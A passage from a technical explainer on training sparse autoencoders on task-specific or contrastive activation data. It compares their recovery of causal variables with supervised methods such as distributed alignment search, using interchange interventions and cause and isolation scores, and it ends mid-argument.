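# Training sparse dictionaries on task-specific or contrastive activation data

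## Sparse dictionaries, causal variables and how the two are compared

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity. The network's state at any one moment is the sum of a few of these directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use sparse dictionaries to split a language model's internal state into parts that a person can inspect and edit. With supervised methods, the researcher instead starts by naming a quantity the model might be using, such as the country a city lies in, and then searches for the part of the internal state that carries it. Most public dictionaries are trained on general web text, and they often do worse than supervised methods at finding a quantity chosen in advance. Researchers disagree on whether training on narrower or paired text would close that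 gap.

### Activations and feature directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, and in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, each residual stream activation has 4,096 numbers. Interpretability researchers often call the individual numbers neurons. A single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated properties of the text, so neurons are not a natural unit of analysis.

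The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write the activation $h$ as a sum of feature directions:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input, for instance whether the text is in French. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions are not perpendicular, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of others.

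The overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning zero on most inputs. For example, two features might share a single dimension, with one raising its value and the other lowering it. If both are rare enough, they almost never occur together, and a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers each almost perfectly. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Sparsity is therefore the reason to hope that the features can be recovered from the activations.

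### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the features of a trained model in advance, so researchers estimate the directions from a large sample of activations. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network in two parts. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat h$:

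$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction in activation space. Shi and colleagues say "latent" rather than "feature" because it remains to be shown that a learned unit matches anything the model uses.

A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with L0 ranging from 20 to about 1,000. Most work uses an L0 between 20 and 200, so well under one per cent of a wide dictionary's latents are active on a typical activation.

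Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The sum stands in for L0, which is a count and so has no useful gradient for training. The columns of $W_D$ keep a fixed length during training, since the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to compensate.

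A dictionary can have a low loss without being meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of one, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each its own latent but would explain nothing about the model.

The SAE variants that recur in the experiments all train to reduce reconstruction error while encouraging sparsity, and differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active. The ReLU SAE is the basic form described above, and its penalty also pulls all strengths towards zero. A Gated SAE uses one path to determine whether a latent is active and another to estimate its strength, and applies the penalty only to the first. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents on each activation, so the researcher sets L0 directly. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per activation across a batch,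 so some activations can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed strength.

The loss is an average over a chosen collection of activations. A general dictionary learns from broad text. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used 500 million tokens of the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with books, code and papers. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 general dictionaries. A narrow dictionary can have the same encoder, decoder and loss, but it learns only or mainly from activations on one task or domain. General dictionaries are practical because each one is trained once, and anyone can then search it for any concept, including ones nobody had in mind during training.

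### Causal variables and interchange interventions

Showing that a dictionary has missed something requires an independent account of what there was to find. In these experiments, that account is a causal model, a small explicit algorithm that researchers propose as a description of what the network does. The causal variables are the algorithm's intermediate quantities.

A competent language model completes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". In *MIB*, a benchmark that compares many kinds of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm for such prompts. It reads the text, looks up the city's country, continent and language, works out which of the three the prompt requires, and outputs that one. For Paris, the three variables are France, Europe and French. Because the algorithm is explicit, one can change a variable by hand and calculate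 the consequences. Changing the continent to Asia changes the answer about the continent to "Asia" and leaves the answers about country and language as they were.

Whether the network contains anything corresponding to these variables is an empirical matter. It is not enough that a classifier can predict the continent from the activation, because a network may hold information that it never uses. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with the value it takes on another input. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, the dataset from which the city example comes, apply it in this way:

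1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of the city's name, at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and stop at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris".
3. Convert both activations into the coordinates under test. These may be the neurons as they are, the latents of an SAE, or the axes of a rotated space.
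4. Overwrite a chosen subset of the Paris coordinates with the Tokyo values and leave the rest alone.
5. Convert the result back into an activation, put it in place, and let the model finish its computation.
6. Read the token that the model predicts next.

If the answer is now "Asia", the chosen coordinates carry the continent. The same swap then goes into the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the coordinates carry the continent without the language; if it answers "Japanese", they carry both. Huang and colleagues write the operation as

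$$\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow F(x')}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the base prompt, $x'$ the source prompt, $F$ the chosen coordinates, $F(x')$ their value on the source prompt, $\mathcal{M}$ the model and $\tau$ the token it predicts. An advantage over setting coordinates to zero or adding noise is that every inserted value is one the model does produce on some real input.

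A causal variable can also be an intermediate result that does not appear in the text. Mueller and colleagues test for the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25 the units sum to more than nine, so the carry is 1; in 30 + 47 it is 0. If some coordinates hold the carry, copying their values from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32.

What a swap can show depends on which inputs the researcher pairs. Paris and Tokyo differ in country, continent and language, so a successful swap on one question doesn't show which of the three it changed, and the researcher needs the further questions to find out. Vienna and Berlin differ in country but share a continent and a main language. Two prompts that differ only in those names are close to what this literature calls a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that match except in one chosen variable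 and whatever depends on it. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's removes most of what the two inputs share and leaves a difference vector.

### The cause and isolation scores

Huang and colleagues turn the two halves of the test into two numbers. Let $F_A$ be the coordinates that a method proposes for attribute $A$, and let $A_E$ be the correct value of that attribute for entity $E$, so that the continent of Paris is Europe. The base prompts mention $E$ and the source prompts mention another entity $E'$. The cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute as intended:

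$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x') = A_{E'}\big)$$

The isolation score uses base prompts $x^*$ that ask about some other attribute $A^*$. It is the share of interventions that leave the answer alone, averaged over all the other attributes in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big)$$

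The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Suppose swapping the proposed continent coordinates changes "Europe" to "Asia" on 80 of 100 continent prompts, and leaves the original answer unchanged on 90 of 100 language prompts and 50 of 100 country prompts. Cause is then 0.8, isolation is 0.7 and the disentanglement score is 0.75.

A score near 0.5 is weak evidence that a method has separated the attributes, because two kinds of intervention that fail to do so also average 0.5. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect isolation but no causal effect, since the researchers keep only prompts that the model already answers correctly. An intervention that changes every attribute of Paris to that of Tokyo has full causal effect but no isolation. A score of 1.0 is not always attainable either. Country determines continent, so a perfect score on country requires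 the model to place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model itself, in which case no method could separate them. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same model, layer and prompts.

### Distributed alignment search

Nothing obliges a model to store a variable in a few neurons, and if the variable lies along a direction that cuts across thousands of them, swapping individual neurons will miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction itself. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates the base and source activations into a new coordinate system, swaps a few of the new coordinates, and rotates back before the model continues. Let $h$ be the base activation, $h'$ the source activation, and $U$ a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular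 directions of unit length. The edited activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + U U^{\top}(h' - h)$$

so the base activation takes on the source's values inside the $k$-dimensional subspace and keeps its own everywhere else.

The directions in $U$ start out random. DAS performs interchange interventions on training pairs and compares the model's prediction with the answer it should give after the swap ("Asia"), which serves as the training label. It then adjusts $U$ by gradient descent while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The original version trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains for isolation, by including prompts about the other attributes in the loss, where the intervention should leave the answer unchanged. DAS learns its subspace for one named variable, so it needs no selection step afterwards.

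Dictionaries are usually compared with DAS, though other methods have since outscored it. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on two extensions of DAS that add a nonlinear step during training. For the country variable in Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler extension raised accuracy averaged over layers from 58 to 70 per cent, and accuracy at the best layer from 64 to 79 per cent. They also warn that a sufficiently flexible search may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. This is less of a concern for plain DAS, which can only rotate, but any method trained on the right answers has some room to construct the variable it is meant to find. A dictionary trained without those answers has much less, which is one reason to care whether dictionaries can find causal variables.

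### Choosing latents from a finished dictionary

An SAE can be trained without labels, but testing it against a causal variable requires them. The trained dictionary contains many thousands of numbered latents, with no indication of which ones represent a variable such as "continent". Before step 4 of the intervention, the experimenter therefore has to choose which latents to swap, using either inputs labelled with the variable's value or pairs of inputs with known consequences.

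Huang and colleagues used labels to choose which latents to intervene on. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and kept the latents whose weight exceeded a threshold. They list the SAE among the unsupervised methods, which is accurate for the dictionary but not for the selection of latents.

Later benchmarks replace the classifier with a learned binary mask, which takes its supervision from interventions, as DAS does. Each latent $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$, and during training the swap is partial:

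$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, z_i(x) + \sigma(m_i/T)\, z_i(x')$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, so every latent starts as a blend of its base and source values. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes each blend towards one value or the other, and by the end the mask either swaps or keeps each latent. Karvonen and colleagues trained their masks on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and scored them on 3,000 others. The dictionary's directions stay fixed, so the mask can only choose among existing latents, whereas DAS can rotate its subspace to any angle. The same masking method works on raw neurons, and comparing the two results directly tests whether the dictionary has helped.

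The two selection rules can disagree. A classifier favours latents that vary with the attribute, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds no guarantee that latents more strongly associated with the attribute have larger effects under intervention.

A poor score may therefore be due to the choice of latents rather than the dictionary. Scores from different rules for selecting latents are not comparable, even on the same prompts.

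Reconstruction error complicates the comparison further. A rotation is exactly reversible, so DAS changes only what it means to change. An SAE returns $\hat h$, which differs from $h$ even before any latent moves, and the model has to continue from that imperfect copy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, give the usual remedy, which is to add only the decoded change to the original activation:

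$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_D (z^{\text{new}} - z)$$

This keeps the error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. But on the city and Nobel laureate prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found that keeping the error often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02, and they left it out. A plausible reason is that the error from a Paris activation still contains information about Paris, which works against the swap.

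### Data, loss or missing information

In the comparisons of Mueller and colleagues, DAS did best overall, while latents from general dictionaries did no better than raw neurons. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the chosen representation, the constraints built into the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure as possible causes of such a result. The selection step is another possible cause. The dispute over narrow and contrastive training concerns what happens before selection. It is about whether a general dictionary fails to isolate a variable because of its data, its loss, or the lack of any information about which factors vary independently of each other.

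One view is that general dictionaries isolate the variable poorly because of their training data. Broad text contains few examples of any particular task, so the latents mostly represent other things. On this view, the same SAE should isolate the variable much better if it is trained on text where the variable appears often.

A second view is that the problem lies in the objective. The loss has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none for any particular variable, so an SAE may merge or split variables whenever that lowers the loss, regardless of the text it is trained on.

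The third view is that only paired inputs supply the missing information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Counterfactual pairs are designed to separate such features, and an SAE trained on difference vectors learns only from what changes within each pair. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tests to general dictionaries, dictionaries trained on sentences with known concepts, and dictionaries trained on difference vectors. It notes that even a few examples in which one concept occurs without the other make separation possible in theory, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit requires pairs and how much requires only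 more varied text.

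## The view that general dictionaries fail because of their training data

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, far fewer than the number of concepts a language model represents, so training has to leave some out. Because the loss is an average over tokens, leaving out rare concepts increases it least. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion*, call this constraint the "fixed latent budget". They suggest that a language model holds arguably trillions of concepts, so even a dictionary with millions of latents ends up describing common and generic patterns if it is trained on the whole web. They propose training a separate dictionary for each domain of interest, such as medicine, instead of training ever wider dictionaries on broad text. The same number of latents then has fewer concepts to cover, so some concepts that were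 too rare for the general dictionary get their own latents.

On this view, general dictionaries miss some causal variables because those variables are rare in web text. The dictionary has no latent for such a variable, and no method of choosing latents can make up for that. The remedy is to train a narrow dictionary, which needs much less text than a general one.

### What a latent saves

The argument can be made exact for a simple case. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with the same strength $a$, and nothing else in the activation overlaps with it. Without a latent for the feature, the SAE misses it completely and has a squared error of $a^2$ on each of those tokens. With a latent of strength $z$, the loss on the same tokens is

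$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true strength because of the penalty. The loss is then $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$, which is lower than $a^2$ by exactly $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. On all other tokens the latent is inactive and costs nothing, so the average saving per token is

$$S = p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

The formula holds when $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. For a weaker feature, the best strength is zero, so a latent does not reduce the loss, however common the feature is.

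An SAE with $N$ latents has the lowest loss when it represents the $N$ features with the largest savings. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* for features of equal strength, where the largest savings come from the $N$ most frequent features. The form of the penalty makes little difference. If it counts active latents, as in a JumpReLU SAE, the saving is $p(a^2 - \lambda)$, which is still proportional to frequency.

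If $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, a latent saves 2.25 each time its feature occurs. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens of web text, the average saving is 0.00000225 per token. If the weakest latent to survive training saves 0.00001 per token, the dictionary has no latent for the rare feature, which would save less than a quarter of that. The feature would have to occur about 4.4 times in a million tokens to match the weakest survivor. A training set of 500 million tokens would still contain about 500 occurrences of the feature, so the shortage is of latents rather than examples.

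Now suppose the feature matters in some task and occurs once in every 15 tokens of task text. If task text makes up a share $m$ of the training data, the feature reaches the threshold when

$$(1 - m)\times 10^{-6} + \frac{m}{15} \ge 4.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

The solution is $m \approx 0.00005$, so task text needs to make up only about 0.005 per cent of the mix, or about 26,000 of 500 million tokens. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because task text also introduces other features that need latents.

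This result is stronger than the case for narrow dictionaries requires, and it makes the view easier to test. In training data drawn only from the task, the feature would appear at about 15,000 times the threshold frequency. If a dictionary trained on that data still fails to isolate the variable, rarity cannot be the reason.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that features are perpendicular and do not occur together. Michaud and colleagues also assume that features are perpendicular, and that each latent responds to only one feature. They acknowledge that real dictionaries violate these assumptions.

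If directions overlap, latents for common features already reconstruct part of the rare one, so a dedicated latent lowers the loss by less than the formula gives. Co-occurrence is a more serious problem because a single latent can then represent a mixture of features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for two features, where the second occurs only when the first does. The loss is lowest when the latent points somewhere between the first feature and the sum of the two. The dictionary then blends the less frequent feature into another latent instead of dropping it.

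The calculation also gives each feature one latent, though some features may take many. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. A common feature like this could use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer ones. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature behaved this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features. Widening a general dictionary would then be a poor way to reach rare variables. But when the researchers also varied the feature's strength, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. They leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem.

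### London boroughs and other rare concepts

The best-known evidence for this view is an early result from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which trained three general dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

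To search for a concept, they started with a prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active latents at the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. They also applied this method to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not.

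The cut-off followed the same rule in all three dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's latents were dead by this standard, leaving about 12 million live ones. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. The worked example's threshold of 4.4 in a million corresponds to roughly 200,000 live latents, which is a plausible number for a public dictionary.

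Later work also suggests that frequency affects what dictionaries learn. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that dictionaries for GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, are organised around the most common short token sequences and reconstruct more frequent sequences with less error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known features, varies how often each feature occurs, on the grounds that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

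This evidence does not establish whether the SAE's training data or the model's matters. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text, and they note that they cannot tell the two effects apart. A concept that is rare in the SAE's data was probably rare in the model's data too, and the model may represent it only weakly, which means a small $a$ in the formula above. Showing the SAE more examples raises $p$ but does not change $a$, and if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, more examples do not help at all.

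A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues describe two latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state, that together identify New York City. An experimenter allowed to swap several latents at once could swap both. This would probably score well on cause, because it changes the city, but worse on isolation, because each latent also carries more general information.

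### Medical dictionaries

In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby combined six public datasets of medical questions into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions. They then trained JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to about a million latents on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

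The medical dictionaries were compared with general dictionaries from the Gemma Scope collection. The architecture was the same, since *Gemma Scope* (2024) also uses JumpReLU, but the general dictionaries were trained on far more tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists 4 billion training tokens for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with a million. The medical dictionaries were trained on 49 million, between 80 and 330 times fewer.

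The main measure was the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - \hat h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope across the whole range of L0. They also scored higher on loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 0 is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros, and a score of 1 is as good as leaving it unchanged.

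GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described what each latent responds to, for up to 1,000 latents per dictionary. The researchers then tested how well each description predicted which passages would activate the latent. The medical latents scored higher. Examples include infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear, while examples from Gemma Scope on the same text include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues also cite the finding that dictionaries trained on chat data capture a chat model's refusal of requests, while those trained on pretraining text do not.

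The gain in variance explained is evidence that latents trained on medical text fit medical activations better. It is weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because an SAE trained to minimise reconstruction error on medical questions should reconstruct them better than one trained on everything, whichever view of causal variables is right. The paper does not describe a separate test set, so part of the advantage may come from text that the medical dictionaries had already seen. All the examples also follow a uniform layout, and a layout that recurs 195,000 times is easy to reconstruct.

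Other early studies suggest how to make the comparison stricter. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, make a similar argument about rare concepts, but their baseline is a general dictionary trained further on web text, and they also test on a second kind of text from the same subject. In the LessWrong post *domain specific saes*, also from 2024, fine-tuning a general dictionary improved its reconstruction of textbooks but hardly changed its latents. A dictionary that explains more variance has therefore not necessarily learned the missing concepts.

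Latents may also be unstable after only 49 million tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and checked how many latents from the smaller runs had a close match in the largest. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction often approached its final level with much less data. A narrow domain has fewer features and may need fewer tokens, but good reconstruction alone does not show that a longer run would find the same latents.

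Concentrating latents on one domain can also split concepts into fragments. O'Neill and colleagues criticize general dictionaries for the same problem, giving the example of diabetes split into elevated blood glucose and insulin resistance. Concepts split when latents are plentiful. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Training a dictionary of the same width on narrower text has a similar effect, and O'Neill and colleagues note that latents become more specific when there are fewer features to learn. That may help someone looking for a specific diagnosis, but someone looking for a single variable such as "continent" may find it scattered over many more latents than in a general dictionary.

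### Linearly predictable reconstruction error

The medical study's other main result concerns the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$. The test comes from an early study, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. It fits a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation as well as possible:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - Bh \rVert_2^2$$

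Engels and colleagues fitted the map, along with a constant term, on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Across Gemma Scope dictionaries, it predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error.

Predictable error suggests missing features. If the dictionary has no latent for feature $i$, the term $f_i w_i$ remains in the error, and a linear readout of the activation can often recover it. The unpredictable part probably has another cause. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 59 per cent for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest. Predictability also falls as width and L0 rise, so a fair comparison between dictionaries has to match both.

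O'Neill and colleagues ran the same test on medical text with Gemma-2-9B across a range of widths and L0 values. A linear map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error than of the general dictionaries' error. This fits the frequency argument, in which medical features without a latent in Gemma Scope stay in its error, while the medical dictionaries have latents for them. The result is better evidence than variance explained because it concerns the kind of error and not just the amount, but it still comes from the medical dictionaries' own domain.

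The paper is inconsistent about the nonlinear error. Let $U$ be the fraction of the activation's variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and $r$ the share of $U$ that the linear map predicts. The nonlinear error is then roughly $U(1-r)$. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher value of this for the medical dictionaries, but in their text they describe it as smaller. The nonlinear error can be larger even when the total error is smaller. For example, a general dictionary with $U = 0.40$ and $r = 0.60$ has a nonlinear error of 0.16, while a medical one with $U = 0.25$ and $r = 0.30$ has 0.175. In the reported measurements, narrow training left less linear error but more nonlinear error than general training did.

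### From reconstruction to causal variables

A dictionary could do well on all these measures and still fail an interchange intervention. Reconstruction depends on all the active latents together, so it can be accurate even if each latent mixes several variables. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with 50. They conclude that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank the ways of allocating latents, and that comparisons should use the same average sparsity and data.

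A readable label doesn't show that the model uses a latent's direction, because labels are scored on how well they predict when the latent is active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that latents often track linguistic structure, such as parts of speech, but that intervening on them frequently leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

The medical study would bear directly on the matter if it included interventions. O'Neill and colleagues write in their discussion that steering evaluations, in which one changes the strength of a latent and observes the output, confirmed more precise control over the model. But the paper's methods, results and appendices contain no steering set-up, prompts or scores. The researchers' summary on the website of the company Baseten, also titled *Resurrecting the salmon* (2025), mentions no steering results and lists causal circuits and targeted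 editing as future work. The study therefore provides no cause or isolation scores, or anything equivalent.

It is also unclear how many variables in causal benchmarks are rare enough for the frequency argument to apply. The carry in two-digit addition may well be, since most web text contains little arithmetic, but countries are not. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual countries, including Rwanda and Iceland, that respond to descriptions of the country as well as its name. A latent for the country of a city just mentioned might be distinct from a latent for text about that country, and much rarer, but defenders of the data view would need to show this. If a dictionary already has latents for a city's country and swapping them still changes the city's language or continent, the problem is probably not that examples of countries were too rare in the training data.

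## The view that the training objective is the limit, whatever the data

A single latent can represent both a city's country and its language simply because that lowers the loss. Researchers who see the training objective as the limit point out that neither term of the loss depends on what the model does with an activation. Suppose the layout of an arithmetic prompt adds a component of length 3 to the activation, which later layers ignore, while the carry adds a component of length 0.1, which determines the answer. Reconstruction error is a squared length, so leaving out the layout adds 9 to the error and leaving out the carry adds 0.01. The sparsity term does not correct this imbalance. Training on more arithmetic makes both components more frequent but leaves the ratio at 900 to 1. On this view, better data would give a better summary of the activations, but that summary need not be a list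 of the variables the model uses.

In an early experiment, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial grammars and then trained SAEs on those models' activations (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*). In a language of arithmetic expressions, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. When the researchers fixed this latent at zero or at large positive or negative values, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions. Fixing a latent for adjectives in a small English grammar also had almost no effect on the output. Rarity in the training data could not explain these results, because all of the SAEs' data came from the task. However, the researchers changed only one latent at a time, so other latents may have carried the same information. Menon and colleagues conclude that the training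 loss has to include causal relevance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* later reported the same pattern in ordinary language models.

### An impossibility theorem

A similar argument appeared earlier in work on images, where researchers hoped that a network trained without labels would separate factors such as an object's shape, colour and position. They called a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation without labels requires assumptions about both the method and the data.

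Let $z$ be a list of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that, for all $u$, $i$ and $j$,

$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere}$$

The first condition means that the scrambled factors $f(z)$ have the same distribution as the original ones. The second means that every scrambled factor depends on every original factor.

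The simplest case is two independent factors with standard normal distributions. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, with the same joint distribution. Any set of images generated from the original factors could equally have come from the rotated ones, so a method given only the images cannot tell which pair is real. A representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, even infinite data would not help. Narrow training changes the distribution instead of adding more samples from the same one, but the theorem also applies to the new distribution if its factors are independent and have a density.

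Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, and the paper acknowledges that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Sparsity is one such structure. It falls outside the theorem because a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs has no probability density. When one of two sparse features is active, the other usually isn't, so their points form a cross instead of a round cloud. Rotating a cross by 45 degrees changes it, so the data reveal the axes. Whether this is enough for SAEs to find the right features depends on how sparse the features are in practice.

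### How much sparsity adds

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out which latents minimise the reconstruction loss under superposition. They found that an SAE generally fails to recover all the true features unless the features are extremely sparse. It recovers them all in the limit where the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, so that almost every activation contains at most one feature.

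One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two features nearly cancel. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears less than half as strong as the first, and the third is missing. Neither error can occur when only one feature is active.

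The proof assumes that features are independent and that overlapping directions never point the same way. It also assumes an SAE with no L1 penalty whose encoder and decoder share weights, although most SAEs do not share them. The result therefore suggests that ordinary SAEs may fail but does not prove it. The concern is especially strong for task data. Any one value, such as France, may be rare among city prompts, but every prompt activates at least three relevant features together, because each city has a country, a continent and a language.

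Other theoretical work is more favourable to sparsity but proves a weaker result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same latents and strengths if reconstruction error is low, no two latents always occur together, and latents active on the same or similar activations have nearly perpendicular directions. Without such conditions, two encoders that use the same dictionary can reconstruct equally well with different latents active.

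Agreement between runs does not show that the latents are the right ones, since two runs can learn the same wrong ones. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the active latents of two TopK runs overlapped by about 40 per cent (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 63 per cent, but these dictionaries scored slightly lower on three SAEBench tests of how well latents capture or isolate known concepts.

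### Combination latents

Even when an SAE reconstructs perfectly, the penalty can favour the wrong latents. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each of length 1. Two separate latents need a strength of 1 each, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent can point along the sum instead:

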